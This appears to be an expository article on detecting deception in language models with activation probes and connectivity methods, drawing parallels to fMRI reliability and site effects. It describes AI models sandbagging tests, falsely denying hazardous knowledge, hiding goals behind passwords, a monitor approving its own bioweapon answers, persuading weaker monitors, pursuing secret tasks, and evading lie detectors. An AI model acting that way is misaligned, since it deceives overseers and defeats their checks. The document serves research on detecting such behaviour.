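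The benchmark sets each detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at this threshold, probes trained on paired instructions did little better than chance on most of the datasets. A language model that judged the transcripts did best overall, but it couldn't detect false denials of hazardous knowledge. In the dataset of these denials, a model says it doesn't know the answer to a dangerous question that it has already answered correctly elsewhere. On this dataset, the benchmark's standard probe scored an AUROC of 0.12 for Llama-3.3-70B, close to the 0.13 that Moustafa and colleagues found.

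Part of the problem was that the benchmark reads Llama's activations at layer 20, a quarter of the way through the model. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe the same way at layer 40, its AUROC was 0.936, but it detected none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

The two results are compatible because AUROC compares lies only with honest answers from the same dataset, whereas the threshold comes from different text. Suppose the threshold is 5 because only a few ordinary answers score higher, while every answer about hazardous knowledge scores between −3 and 2. The lies can then score higher than every honest answer in their dataset and still fall below the threshold.

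Even the 0.936 owes a lot to wording. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, or 89.9%, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers, or 6.8%. A detector that flags every "I don't know" and reads no activations would have this AUROC:

(1 + 0.899 − 0.068) / 2 = 0.916

Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, these were 78 lies and 112 honest replies, and the layer-40 probe's AUROC fell to 0.779.

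They also built a detector of whether the model knows an answer, which needs no examples of lying. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and wrote the same denials into the model's reply after each question. They used the average difference in activations between the two sets as a direction for "knows the answer". As a check, they scored the same replies with 1,000 random directions.

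| Model | AUROC of the knowledge direction | AUROC that 97.5% of random directions fall below |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

A random direction can separate lies from honest denials surprisingly well because the two answer different questions, so their activations differ in many ways unrelated to honesty. The knowledge direction clearly beats this random baseline on two models but only barely on Qwen. The Gemma result is hard to interpret because it is based on only 34 lies.

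A third approach has the model play deceptive and honest characters and uses the difference between its average activations in the two roles. On Llama, this method's average score across five datasets was 0.899, compared with 0.682 for the benchmark's own probe, but on Qwen it did worse than that probe. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed detectors to flag only 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six they compared caught half the lies on any model.

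### Correlations between neurons

All these detectors work on activations directly. Zheng and colleagues' graph probing instead uses the correlations between activations. It was much better than using activations directly at predicting how well a model would predict a text, and also better at estimating the date of an artwork or the location of a place from its name. Most of the useful information was in the strongest correlations, and the top 1% alone still predicted the model's performance on a text better than activations did.

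The comparison gives the edges an advantage, though. A layer with 768 activations yields almost 300,000 distinct edges, so the classifier has far more inputs. In the tests on dates and places, the competing probe received each activation averaged over the text, which discards information about how the activations vary together. The main experiments also used texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens, but many lies are only a sentence long.

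Neither test involved lying. The nearest application is to hallucinations, in which a model makes something up without necessarily knowing that it is false. In *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) detected hallucinations with 79% to 91% accuracy in three models that process images and text. Simple classifiers that used only the text reached at most 66%. The researchers present the result as evidence that the edges carry information and do not present their method as a competitive detector. They compared it only with the text classifiers.

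One of the probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained comes closer to a connectivity classifier for lying. At each token, it combines the activations from six layers into a short list of numbers, then computes each number's average and the covariances between the numbers across tokens. Covariance is correlation without the rescaling, so this probe uses something very like edges, and it can classify a single answer. On Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, it detected when an agent was secretly pursuing a second task with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.89 for a set of linear probes. But another probe that computes no covariances also scored 0.98, so the advantage may come from using many tokens and layers together, which both probes do.

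### Correlations between attention heads during sandbagging

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) borrows most directly from brain research. It studies sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could, and cites Jiang and colleagues' experiment as part of its motivation. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues gave four models 400 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One prompt told the model to answer correctly, and the other gave it an incentive to answer wrongly.

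Attention heads take the place of brain regions in this study, and questions take the place of moments in time. The researchers recorded each head's output at the last token before the answer. Because this output is a list of numbers, they couldn't use Pearson's formula directly. Instead, they found the weighted sum of one head's numbers that correlates best with a weighted sum of the other's, then the next best pair, and so on. This gives several correlations, ρ₁ to ρ_K, which they combine into one edge:

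S = −½ Σ log(1 − ρᵣ²)

Strong correlations add much more to the edge than weak ones do. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.14, while one of 0.9 adds 0.83. If the two heads' outputs are jointly normally distributed, S estimates how much information one head's output gives about the other's.

The researchers first used 400 other questions, which the models answered honestly, to sort the heads into communities, groups of heads that correlate closely with one another. In each condition, they then kept the strongest 25% of pairs of heads. For each head, they counted the connections within its community as a share of all the connections it could have.

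The average share was 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points lower under sandbagging across all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of finding communities. Rewording the honest prompt changed the share by at most 0.24 points, and in every combination the drop under sandbagging was more than four times as large.

Under sandbagging, some of the strongest connections moved from within communities to between them. This can't mean that the heads became less connected overall, because both conditions keep exactly 25% of pairs. In Mistral-24B, with one of the methods, about 28% of the retained edges were within communities in the honest condition and 24% under sandbagging. The 16 results aren't independent, since each model contributes four groupings of the same heads. Agreement across four models is good evidence, but weaker than 16 separate experiments would be.

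The researchers then tested whether the heads that lost the most connections within their communities contribute to the wrong answers. They set those heads' outputs to zero at the last token before the answer and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Accuracy on MMLU while sandbagging | Nothing removed | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
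|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.25% | 22.40% | 53.00% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.25% | 27.05% | 64.75% |

Removing random heads from the same layers, or with similar numbers of connections, also recovered less accuracy on average in all four models. Removing the selected heads lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. In a larger test of Mistral with 13,228 questions, the gain was smaller, between 12 and 18 points depending on how the researchers calculated the edges. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by just under a point.

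In each of nine models that sandbagged, choosing heads by their change in connectivity also recovered more accuracy than choosing them by their change in activation. The difference was usually small, with a median of 2.3 points, but it was 32 points in one model and 50 in another. Niyigaba and colleagues' result is therefore much more useful for recovering hidden abilities than for detecting lies.

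The method needs hundreds of questions to produce a single graph, so it can't judge individual answers. An examiner could in principle use it to check a whole exam for sandbagging, but would need an honest graph of the same model for comparison, because models differ from each other more than honesty and sandbagging do. With the same method of finding communities, the share was 5.94% in Mistral while it was sandbagging and 5.15% in Qwen while it was honest. Niyigaba and colleagues had no honest graph for models trained to hide an ability until they receive a password, so they used the same model with the opening of a cooperative answer already written for it.

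The study also has no condition in which someone openly asks for wrong answers, as a teacher might for a quiz. A model that supplied them would deceive nobody, but it would still have to work out the right answer and avoid it, as in Jiang and colleagues' inverse blocks. The researchers tried five other prompts on two of the models, including instructions to answer at random and to refuse, and connectivity changed by at most 0.21 points. But neither of those instructions requires the model to know the right answer. The lower connectivity could therefore reflect deliberately choosing wrong answers, whether or not anyone is being deceived. The ablation test has the same problem, since the heads that the researchers removed might only carry out an instruction to be wrong.

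Attention heads, like electrodes, can correlate because they share a source. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream in parallel, so none receives another's output, and an edge between two of them must come from their shared input. An edge between heads in different layers could come from shared input or from the later head reading the earlier one's output.

A change in this shared input can look like a change in how the heads are organised. Suppose two heads each output the same signal from the stream plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If the signal's variance across questions is V, the correlation between their outputs is V / (V + 1). When V falls from 1 to 0.25, the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.2, even though both heads process their input as before. If this happens mainly within one community, its edges drop out of the top 25% and edges elsewhere replace them,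 which is the pattern the researchers found.

The model's weights are the same in both conditions, so something in the stream must differ between honesty and sandbagging. The shared signal might be the answer the model is about to give, although the small effect of the random-answer prompt counts against that. It could also be the subject of the question. The researchers could check both explanations by removing from each head's output whatever the subject and the chosen answer predict, then recalculating the edges.

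### The case for white-box detection

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues for white-box tools by citing three weaknesses of monitors that read only text. These monitors have no access to a model's internal state, one that is both trustworthy and capable enough is hard to find, and they may fail once developers train a model against them. FAR.AI's Deception Team built three model organisms to illustrate the first two weaknesses.

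One model organism uses the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question. It denies having this goal unless the user supplies a password, and nothing in the denial shows that it is false. A second organism acts as a monitor and judges other models' answers accurately, but always approves its own answers about biological weapons. The third writes a program that works only on the one test it has seen, then adds an argument that persuades a weaker monitor to accept the program.

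A linear probe can't collude with a model or be persuaded by one, because it has no goals and can't follow an argument. It also doesn't require a trustworthy monitor as capable as the model being monitored. For detecting hidden goals, the team relies on its argument that a model that lies strategically probably has to represent the truth internally. If detectors worked well enough, developers could find deceptive models during testing and correct them before release, instead of having to get alignment right the first time. The team concedes that black-box monitors may work better in new situations, since they are language models with broad knowledge, while a probe is limited to what its training examples contain.

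Hollinsworth and colleagues, also at FAR.AI, addressed that weakness with more data. They trained probes on 152,980 conversations of 28 kinds and tested them on agents that secretly carried out a second task while doing ordinary computer work. They scored each step with their usual comparison of inserted "Yes" and "No" replies. On two sets of tasks, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors, and cost a small fraction as much to run. On the first set, performance was still improving when they ran out of training data.

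The gap was larger when the detectors were set to flag only 1% of innocent steps. On the largest Qwen model, where the difference was greatest, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after an agent had begun its secret task than the Kimi K3 text monitor did. Even at this strict threshold, an honest agent that takes 100 steps would set off one false alarm on average, and the researchers acknowledge that false alarms could be a problem in real use.

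The text monitors were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't see the agents' written reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld it because they expect such reasoning to become less informative in future models. Monitors based on leading commercial models did worse than they might have because the models' providers blocked some requests. The results therefore show that probes can beat a monitor that sees only actions, but not that they can beat the best monitoring available today.

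White-box methods should have the clearest advantage on model organisms that deny their hidden goals. In another test on eight such models, probes separated false denials from honest ones with AUROCs of at least 0.90 in five of them. However, comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked if it had been truthful worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. This comparison uses only the model's output probabilities, so much of the information in these cases was available without reading activations.

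*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* reports that a model trained against a lie detector may learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest.

### How Anthropic uses activations

Anthropic already reads its Claude models' activations when it tests and monitors them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why the company's interpretability team now considers this more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Monitors that read text have less evidence when models write down less of their reasoning.

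Some of Anthropic's tools, unlike probes, don't need labelled lies. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

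The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

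## Test-retest reliability

Lindsey's judgment that Anthropic's monitors are not yet reliable enough could refer to many kinds of failure. In measurement research, reliability means more narrowly that repeated measurements of an unchanged subject should agree. Neuroscientists test this by scanning the same people twice, and most connectivity edges show poor agreement between scans.

### The intraclass correlation

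The standard measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that comes from stable differences between subjects. For k scans per person, a common version is:

ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) · MSW)

MSW, the mean square within people, is the variance across each person's repeated scans, averaged over all people. MSB, the mean square between people, is k times the variance of people's averages. Chance variation between scans also spreads those averages apart, so the formula subtracts MSW to leave only the stable differences between people.

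Suppose researchers scan a group twice and find that one edge has an MSB of 1.8 and an MSW of 1.0. Then:

ICC = (1.8 − 1.0) / (1.8 + 1.0) = 0.29

About 29% of the variance in the edge's values reflects lasting differences between people, and the rest is variation from one scan to the next. If the values are normally distributed, someone in the top half of the group on the first scan has a 59% probability of being in the top half on the second, compared with 50% by chance.

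Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, use the labels customarily given to ICCs, which are poor below 0.40, fair from 0.40 to 0.60, good from 0.60 to 0.75, and excellent above 0.75. They say the ICC should be at least 0.8 for clinical use and at least 0.9 for conclusions about a single person.

### How well brain measurements repeat

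Noble, Scheinost and Constable (2019), in *A decade of test-retest reliability of functional connectivity*, pooled 25 studies and found that individual edges had a mean ICC of 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.36), the same ICC as in the example. Edges tended to be more reliable when the recordings were longer, the scans were closer together in time, and people were awake with their eyes open. Strong edges within a single network of the cortex were also more reliable than most.

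Tozzi, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Test-retest reliability of the human functional connectome over consecutive days*, measured reliability under close to ideal conditions, using scans of 833 healthy young adults who each spent half an hour at rest in the scanner on two consecutive days. The median ICC was between 0.41 and 0.47, depending on how the brain was divided into regions. Only 6–8% of edges had good reliability, and about one in a thousand had excellent reliability. The same people would therefore rank quite differently a day later on most of the tens of thousands of edges that a classifier for a lasting trait takes as inputs.

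Group averages of connectivity are far more stable between sessions than the ways individuals differ from them. In *The YOUth cohort study*, the average connectivity of all participants in the first session correlated at 0.95 with the average in the second, while the mean ICC of individual edges was 0.36. The average is easy to reproduce because people's brains share a common pattern, such as strong connections between matching regions of the left and right hemispheres.

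Elliott and colleagues found the same contrast in studies that measured how strongly a region responded to a task. The mean ICC was 0.397 across 77 sets of measurements. It was 0.705 across another 13, but for those the original researchers had reported only the ICCs that passed some minimum. Elliott and colleagues then analysed 11 common tasks in two newer datasets of 45 and 20 people. Every task activated the expected region in the group as a whole, yet the mean ICC in those regions was 0.25 in one dataset and 0.31 in the other. Average cortical thickness, measured in the same people, had ICCs of about 0.95, so the scanners themselves didn't cause the low reliability.

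The tasks were part of the problem. Experimenters had designed them to produce the same response in everyone, which leaves few differences between people to measure. Most task measures are also differences between two conditions, and subtraction removes much of what is stable about a person while keeping the noise of both. If each condition has reliability R, the two conditions correlate at c across people, and their variances are equal, then:

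reliability of the difference = (R − c) / (1 − c)

If two measurements have equal variance, a reliability of R = 0.8 each, and a correlation of c = 0.6, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5. This would be a problem for someone who wanted to use the difference between lying and truth-telling to rank people by how strongly their brains respond to lying.

### Scan length, movement and sleepiness

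A longer recording should be more reliable because it averages out more noise. If every stretch of the recording had independent errors, making it n times as long would give:

new ICC = n · ICC / (1 + (n − 1) · ICC)

Doubling the length of a recording would raise an ICC of 0.29 to 0.45, and quadrupling the length would raise it to 0.62. Falkowski and Szwed (2026), in *Nine minutes is enough*, found a much smaller benefit. They scanned 25 students twice, a month apart, and cut the 13-minute recordings to various lengths from five minutes up. The mean ICC levelled off at 0.35 to 0.40. One explanation is that some errors last for a whole session. If a student is tired on the first day and alert on the second, a longer recording only measures the tiredness more precisely.

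Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, report higher reliability, at 0.39 for six minutes of data, 0.48 for 20 minutes and 0.79 for an hour. But these figures come from three projects with different age groups and scanners. Tozzi and colleagues used scans from the same project that produced the 0.79, but their median was no higher than 0.47. Marek and colleagues compared whole tables of edges from two halves of each person's data, so part of the agreement they found probably comes from the pattern that all brains share.

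Head movement can lower or raise the ICC. Falkowski and Szwed also compared the overall shape of each student's network between sessions. With the faster of their two scanning methods, the match was best for scans of about nine minutes, then worsened as movement built up and differed more between the two sessions. With the slower method, scan length made no significant difference. The faster method also had usable data from only 22 students, so the nine-minute result is a weak basis for a general rule.

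Movement raises the ICC when the same people fidget in every scan. Noble and colleagues found that edges were often more reliable in studies that did not correct for artifacts, probably because the artifacts repeated. They warn against pursuing reliability at the expense of validity. Similarly, when Tozzi and colleagues removed the signal that all regions share, which can include the effects of breathing, the median ICC fell to between 0.31 and 0.39. We can't tell from the ICC whether the correction removed a repeatable artifact, real brain activity or both.

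People also get drowsy in scanners. Wang, Han and colleagues (*Improving the Test-Retest Reliability of Resting State fMRI*, 2017) tracked drowsiness through heartbeat timing, which varies more as people get sleepy. They scanned 17 people twice, three months apart, and calculated edges from the sleepier half of each recording, the more alert half and randomly chosen halves. Leaving out the sleepy parts improved reliability, and the comparison with random halves shows that the amount of data did not cause the improvement.

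Chang and Li (2026) applied the same idea to spontaneous thoughts in *Excluding spontaneous thought periods enhances functional connectivity test–retest reliability*. They used recordings of 86 volunteers who spoke aloud in the scanner whenever a thought came to them. The mean ICC was 0.37 to 0.38 in periods without such thoughts and 0.23 to 0.24 in periods with them. Some of that difference must come from the amount of data. Chang and Li split each kind of period into four pieces for comparison, and the pieces averaged 45 images for periods without spontaneous thoughts and 32 for periods with them.

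Variation from sleepiness and wandering thoughts counts as noise here only because the researchers wanted to measure a lasting trait. Someone building a drowsiness detector would want to measure that variation.

### From low reliability to large samples

An unreliable measurement weakens any correlation that depends on it. Elliott and colleagues give the standard formula:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the label)

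Suppose an edge with a reliability of 0.29 has a true correlation of 0.5 with a trait, and the questionnaire that measures the trait has a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.29 × 0.8) = 0.24. To have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, a study needs about 29 people if it is 0.5 and about 130 if it is 0.24.

Marek and colleagues combined data from about 50,000 people to measure how strongly brain structure and connectivity correlate with traits such as cognitive ability and mental health, and found that such studies need far more participants than they usually have. In their main sample of 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. The typical brain-imaging study has about 25 participants. At that size, chance alone can shift a correlation by as much as 0.52 in either direction, so two teams can reach opposite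 conclusions about the same connection.

Low reliability only partly explains why these correlations are so small. Marek and colleagues put the reliability of connectivity in that sample at 0.48 and that of the cognitive test at 0.90. Even a full correction for both would raise the largest correlation only from 0.16 to 0.16 / √(0.48 × 0.90) = 0.24. Most individual edges have very little to do with these traits, so their correlations would stay small even with better scans.

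A classifier can do better by combining many weak edges. In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, a reply to Marek and colleagues, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) analysed six traits, including age and cognitive ability. Using all the edges together and testing on held-out people, they got replicable results for five of the six traits with samples of 75 to 500, compared with three when they used Marek and colleagues' algorithm. The data came from young adults and a single high-quality scanner, and Spisak and colleagues caution against generalising too far.

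Both teams agree that studies comparing different states of the same person don't need thousands of people. Spisak and colleagues cite a model of physical pain trained on only 20 people, which had an ICC of 0.84 and worked on more than 600 people from 20 other studies.

### Ranking people and separating states

A measurement with a low ICC is bad at distinguishing people, but it may still be very good at distinguishing two states of one person, as these invented values of one edge show.

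| | Honest, day 1 | Honest, day 2 | Lying, day 1 | Lying, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Ben | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Cleo | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The ranking of the three people changes from day to day, and the ICC is below zero in both conditions, but a threshold of 0.3 would still identify every lie. Jiang and colleagues compared lying and truthful blocks from the same volunteers, so poor ICCs alone would not undermine their classifier. Poor ICCs would be a serious problem for a disease classifier, which has to distinguish between people.

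Stable differences between people can even make a state harder to detect. Suppose lying raises Ana's edge from 0.5 to 0.6 and Ben's from 0.2 to 0.3 on every day of testing. The ICC is perfect and lying has the same effect on both, but no single threshold works because Ana's honest value is higher than Ben's lying value. Topics can cause the same problem in a language model, as with the probe that ranked false denials of hazardous knowledge above honest ones but scored all of them below the benchmark's threshold.

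A detector of a state therefore needs a different kind of reliability. The difference between lying and honesty must have the same direction in every measurement and be large enough to cross the threshold, even if the ranking of people or topics changes.

### What varies in a language model

A language model has no head to move and doesn't get sleepy. Because the same text produces the same activations apart from rounding, scoring one transcript twice would give an ICC of nearly 1 and reveal nothing. The variation comes from other sources:

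- Users can phrase the same request in many ways.
- A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.
- Researchers choose the examples and instructions that a probe learns from.
- A random seed decides which examples they sample and, in more complex probes, the starting weights.

An ordinary linear probe fitted by logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so refitting it to the same examples with a different random seed gives the same probe.

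When Natarajan and colleagues repeated their analysis on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instruction pair again explained about 71% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 5.8% for the layer and 4.5% for the training facts. This share is roughly like an ICC with instruction pairs in place of people, so the AUROCs of two probes trained with the same pair, but with the other settings chosen at random, would correlate at about 0.7.

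So two teams could both report training a deception probe on Llama but have detectors of very different quality, just because one wrote "deceptive person" and the other chose different words. This is more like two clinics using different questionnaires under the same name than like scanner noise, since each team would get much the same probe if it repeated its own procedure.

Some changes of wording make little difference. Natarajan and colleagues compared the scores of 16 probes, each for one kind of deception. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, false alarms, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, which makes them almost interchangeable. The counterfeiting probe differed from all the others.

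To check whether the best probe for a dataset stays the best, they also split each dataset in half at random ten times, each time picking the probe with the highest AUROC on one half and looking up its rank on the other. That probe ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, and in the top three in 67%. For lies told on instruction, the same probe ranked first every time. For one of the harder datasets, the rankings on the two halves correlated at only 0.20, so which probe ranked first was mostly luck.

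### The same detection from different neurons

A detector's score can be stable even when its parts are not. *H-Neurons*, a 2025 paper, reported that a tiny fraction of a language model's neurons predict and partly control its hallucinations. A neuron here is one number inside the feed-forward part of a layer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) tested that claim on two small Google models.

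A replication on Gemma 3 4B sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. It then trained a probe on the model's 348,160 neurons, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and counted any neuron with a nonzero weight as a hallucination neuron. The detection result replicated. Nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.81 on general trivia, and eight gave 0.97 on biomedical questions. On a set of questions from web searches, four neurons gave only 0.63.

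The choice of neurons was less reliable. Of the 22 neurons selected in the runs that Cavus and colleagues examined, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep only one, and a small change in the training examples can change which one is kept.

The researchers drew five random resamples of the training examples and selected neurons again from each. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the dataset. Two selections of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 share about six. When the researchers instead used a penalty that spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection ranked among the top neurons.

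No neuron was selected for all three datasets, yet the probe trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the biomedical questions. The signal therefore seems to be spread over many neurons, so that several small groups of them can each be used to detect it. Boxo and colleagues found similar evidence for deception, since they could remove one direction after another and still train a working probe.

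The scores also varied, at least where detection was weak. The AUROC for the web questions was 0.63 in one run and 0.70 in another. Requiring ten identical verdicts makes the test easier than real use because it removes every question that the model answers correctly only some of the time. A monitor would have to score those answers too.

If a detector only has to flag hallucinations, it doesn't matter if the selected neurons change on retest, because any of the interchangeable groups will do. But researchers who want to explain hallucination, or prevent it by switching neurons off, need to know that the group they found isn't just one of many substitutes.

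The same caution applies to the 15 edges that recurred in most of Jiang and colleagues' rounds. Any two rounds shared at least 124 of their 126 training networks, so the selection was unlikely to change much. Random resampling would have been a harder test because it leaves out about 37% of the examples each time.

### A repeat-measurement test for probes

A researcher could test a deception probe's reliability by changing one thing at a time:

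| What changes | What stays fixed | What the variation reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Probe, facts and reason to lie | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Sampled answer | Probe and prompt | Sensitivity to how the model happens to express a lie |
| Training examples and seed | Instruction pair and test answers | Stability of the fitting procedure |
| Instruction pair | Training facts and test answers | Dependence on the researcher's choice of words |

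The test might start with 200 situations, each with an honest version and a lying version based on the same facts. The researcher would rephrase every version ten times and sample several answers to each. They would also need to recheck the labels each time, because a small change in the prompt can turn a lie into an honest answer. Niyigaba and colleagues' comparison of reworded honest prompts is a small version of the first row. The first two rows use a frozen probe and the last two use a refitted one, which can succeed where the frozen probe fails.

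For a detector of a state, the most useful result is the gap between the scores of a lie and its honest counterpart. Suppose this gap averages 2 and is normally distributed across rewordings. The honest answer would then score higher than the lie in about 2% of rewordings if the standard deviation were 1, and in about 16% if it were 2.

The researcher should also count how many lies the probe catches in every wording. Suppose a probe catches 94% of lies on average. If it always misses the same 6%, rewording a lie doesn't change whether the probe catches it. If it misses a random 6% each time, a lie told in ten different ways has a 46% chance of being missed at least once. A single round of testing would give the same sensitivity in both cases.

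Repetition can also make a probe more reliable. Under the formula for longer recordings, averaging the scores of four rewordings would raise reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. This is easier with a language model, which only has to process more text, than in brain research, where people have to stay in the scanner for longer. But averaging can't remove an error that all the rewordings share, such as a probe's tendency to give high scores to a certain topic, just as a longer scan can't correct for a volunteer who is tired throughout.

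The ordinary ICC is the right measure when a detector has to distinguish between models, for example to find the one with a hidden goal. Models then stand in for people, and reworded questions for repeated scans. Finding enough models is difficult. Elliott and colleagues note that correlations begin to stabilise at around 150 observations, but Hollinsworth and colleagues tested false denials on only eight model organisms. With eight models and two questions each, an estimated ICC of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from below zero to almost 0.9.

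## Site effects and transfer to new sources of data

A brain measurement can give the same result every time it is repeated and still mislead a classifier, because each scanner and clinic affects the data in its own way. Neuroscientists call this a site effect. Scanning someone twice on the same machine doesn't reveal it, because both scans are affected in the same way.

### How a site marks a scan

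The Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE) is a public archive that pools resting scans from many laboratories. *Multisite functional connectivity MRI classification of autism* (Nielsen, Zielinski and colleagues, 2013) used scans from 16 of its sites. The scanners and their settings differed slightly, scan lengths varied between sites, and some people kept their eyes open while others closed them. Each site also had its own criteria for diagnosing autism and recruiting healthy volunteers, although most used the same two standard assessments.

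Even a simple difference in noise changes every edge. If two regions' signals each have a variance of S, and the scanner adds independent noise with a variance of N to both, then:

observed r = true r × S / (S + N)

A true correlation of 0.6 between two brain regions becomes 0.48 on a scanner whose noise variance is a quarter of the signal's, and 0.30 on one where the two variances are equal. The noisier scanner would lower everyone's measured correlations, whether or not they had the disease.

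Sites also differ in their mix of patients. One clinic may see mostly adults with severe symptoms and another mostly children with mild ones, so a classifier trained at the first may rely on features that patients at the second don't share.

A classifier can use scanner differences as a shortcut to the diagnosis when some sites have a larger share of patients than others. If every site had the same share, these differences would only add noise. Suppose two sites scan 100 people each, and 80 of those at site A are patients but only 20 of those at site B. A classifier that can recognise only the scanner labels everyone at A a patient and everyone at B healthy. It classifies 80 people correctly at each site, so its accuracy is 80% although it has learned nothing about the disease.

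Testing on randomly held-out people wouldn't reveal the problem, because their scans come from the same two scanners. At a third site, the classifier would make the same prediction for everyone and its AUROC would be 0.5. Researchers therefore get a much more realistic estimate of performance by holding out whole sites.

### Autism classifiers at one site and at many

Earlier connectivity classifiers for autism were about 80% accurate at single sites. Nielsen and colleagues tried to replicate this with 964 people, 447 of whom had autism. They correlated 7,266 small regions with one another, which gave 26.4 million edges per person. For each person, they used the other 963 to predict every edge twice, once as if the person had autism and once as if not, and checked which prediction was closer to the actual value. Edges that differed more between the groups got more weight.

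Accuracy was 55.7% with all the edges and 60.0% with only the edges that differed most clearly between the groups. Always answering "no autism" would have been 53.6% accurate.

Even 60.0% may be slightly high. The researchers compared several sets of edges and chose the cut-off score using the same people they reported accuracy on. They also held out one person at a time, so the training data always included other people from that person's site. Accuracy is likely to be lower at a clinic with a new scanner.

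Site differences probably explain only part of the drop from 80%. Small studies at one site tend to overestimate accuracy, and many ABIDE scans were short. Accuracy was higher at sites with longer scans, which fits the evidence that longer scans make edge measurements more reliable.

King, Prigge and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability and reproducibility of functional connectivity in autism*, asked whether the connectivity differences themselves recur from site to site. They took eight methods from earlier autism research, such as comparing matching regions of the two hemispheres, and applied them to both releases of ABIDE. They excluded 824 of the 2,226 people because of head movement and poor image quality. They also tested 90 males in Utah, each scanned for about half an hour in a newer scanner.

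No method gave reproducible results across the individual sites, the combined samples and the Utah group, and results were consistent only in large samples. Some of this disagreement would have occurred even with identical scanners, because King and colleagues kept sites with as few as ten participants with usable data, and at that size chance alone can hide or reverse a small difference.

*Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge* (Traut et al., 2022) reports a more encouraging result from a blind competition. In it, 146 entrants built classifiers to detect autism from brain anatomy and connectivity, and the organisers scored them on private data. The ten best had an AUROC of about 0.80 on that data, and 0.72 when the organisers later tested them on people from a site that had played no part in the challenge. So the scans contain information about autism that carries over to a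 new site, but scores on the private data overstated how well the classifiers would do there.

Other teams have reported classifiers that generalise, in the sense that they still do clearly better than chance on new groups of people. Yahata and colleagues (2016) built a classifier from 16 edges, which they selected using data from 181 Japanese adults at three sites. Its AUROC fell from 0.93 in that group to 0.76 in 88 adults from the United States. Itahashi and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 730 Japanese adults and found that it also worked on adults in the United States and Belgium, and on children and adolescents.

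### Correcting for the site

The simplest correction is to standardise within each site, subtracting the site's mean from every edge and usually dividing by its standard deviation. This removes scanner effects but can also remove some of the disease's effect on the data.

Suppose an edge is truly 0.10 stronger in patients, and site A's scanner adds 0.20 to it. With the same 80% and 20% shares of patients as before, the averages are:

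| | Patients | Healthy people | Site mean | Patients after subtraction | Healthy people after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Site B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

Before the correction, the average patient across both sites scores 0.22 higher than the average healthy person, and more than half of that gap comes from the scanner. After the correction, the gap is 0.06, which is smaller than the true 0.10. Site A's mean is high partly because most people there are patients, so subtracting it also removes some of the disease's effect.

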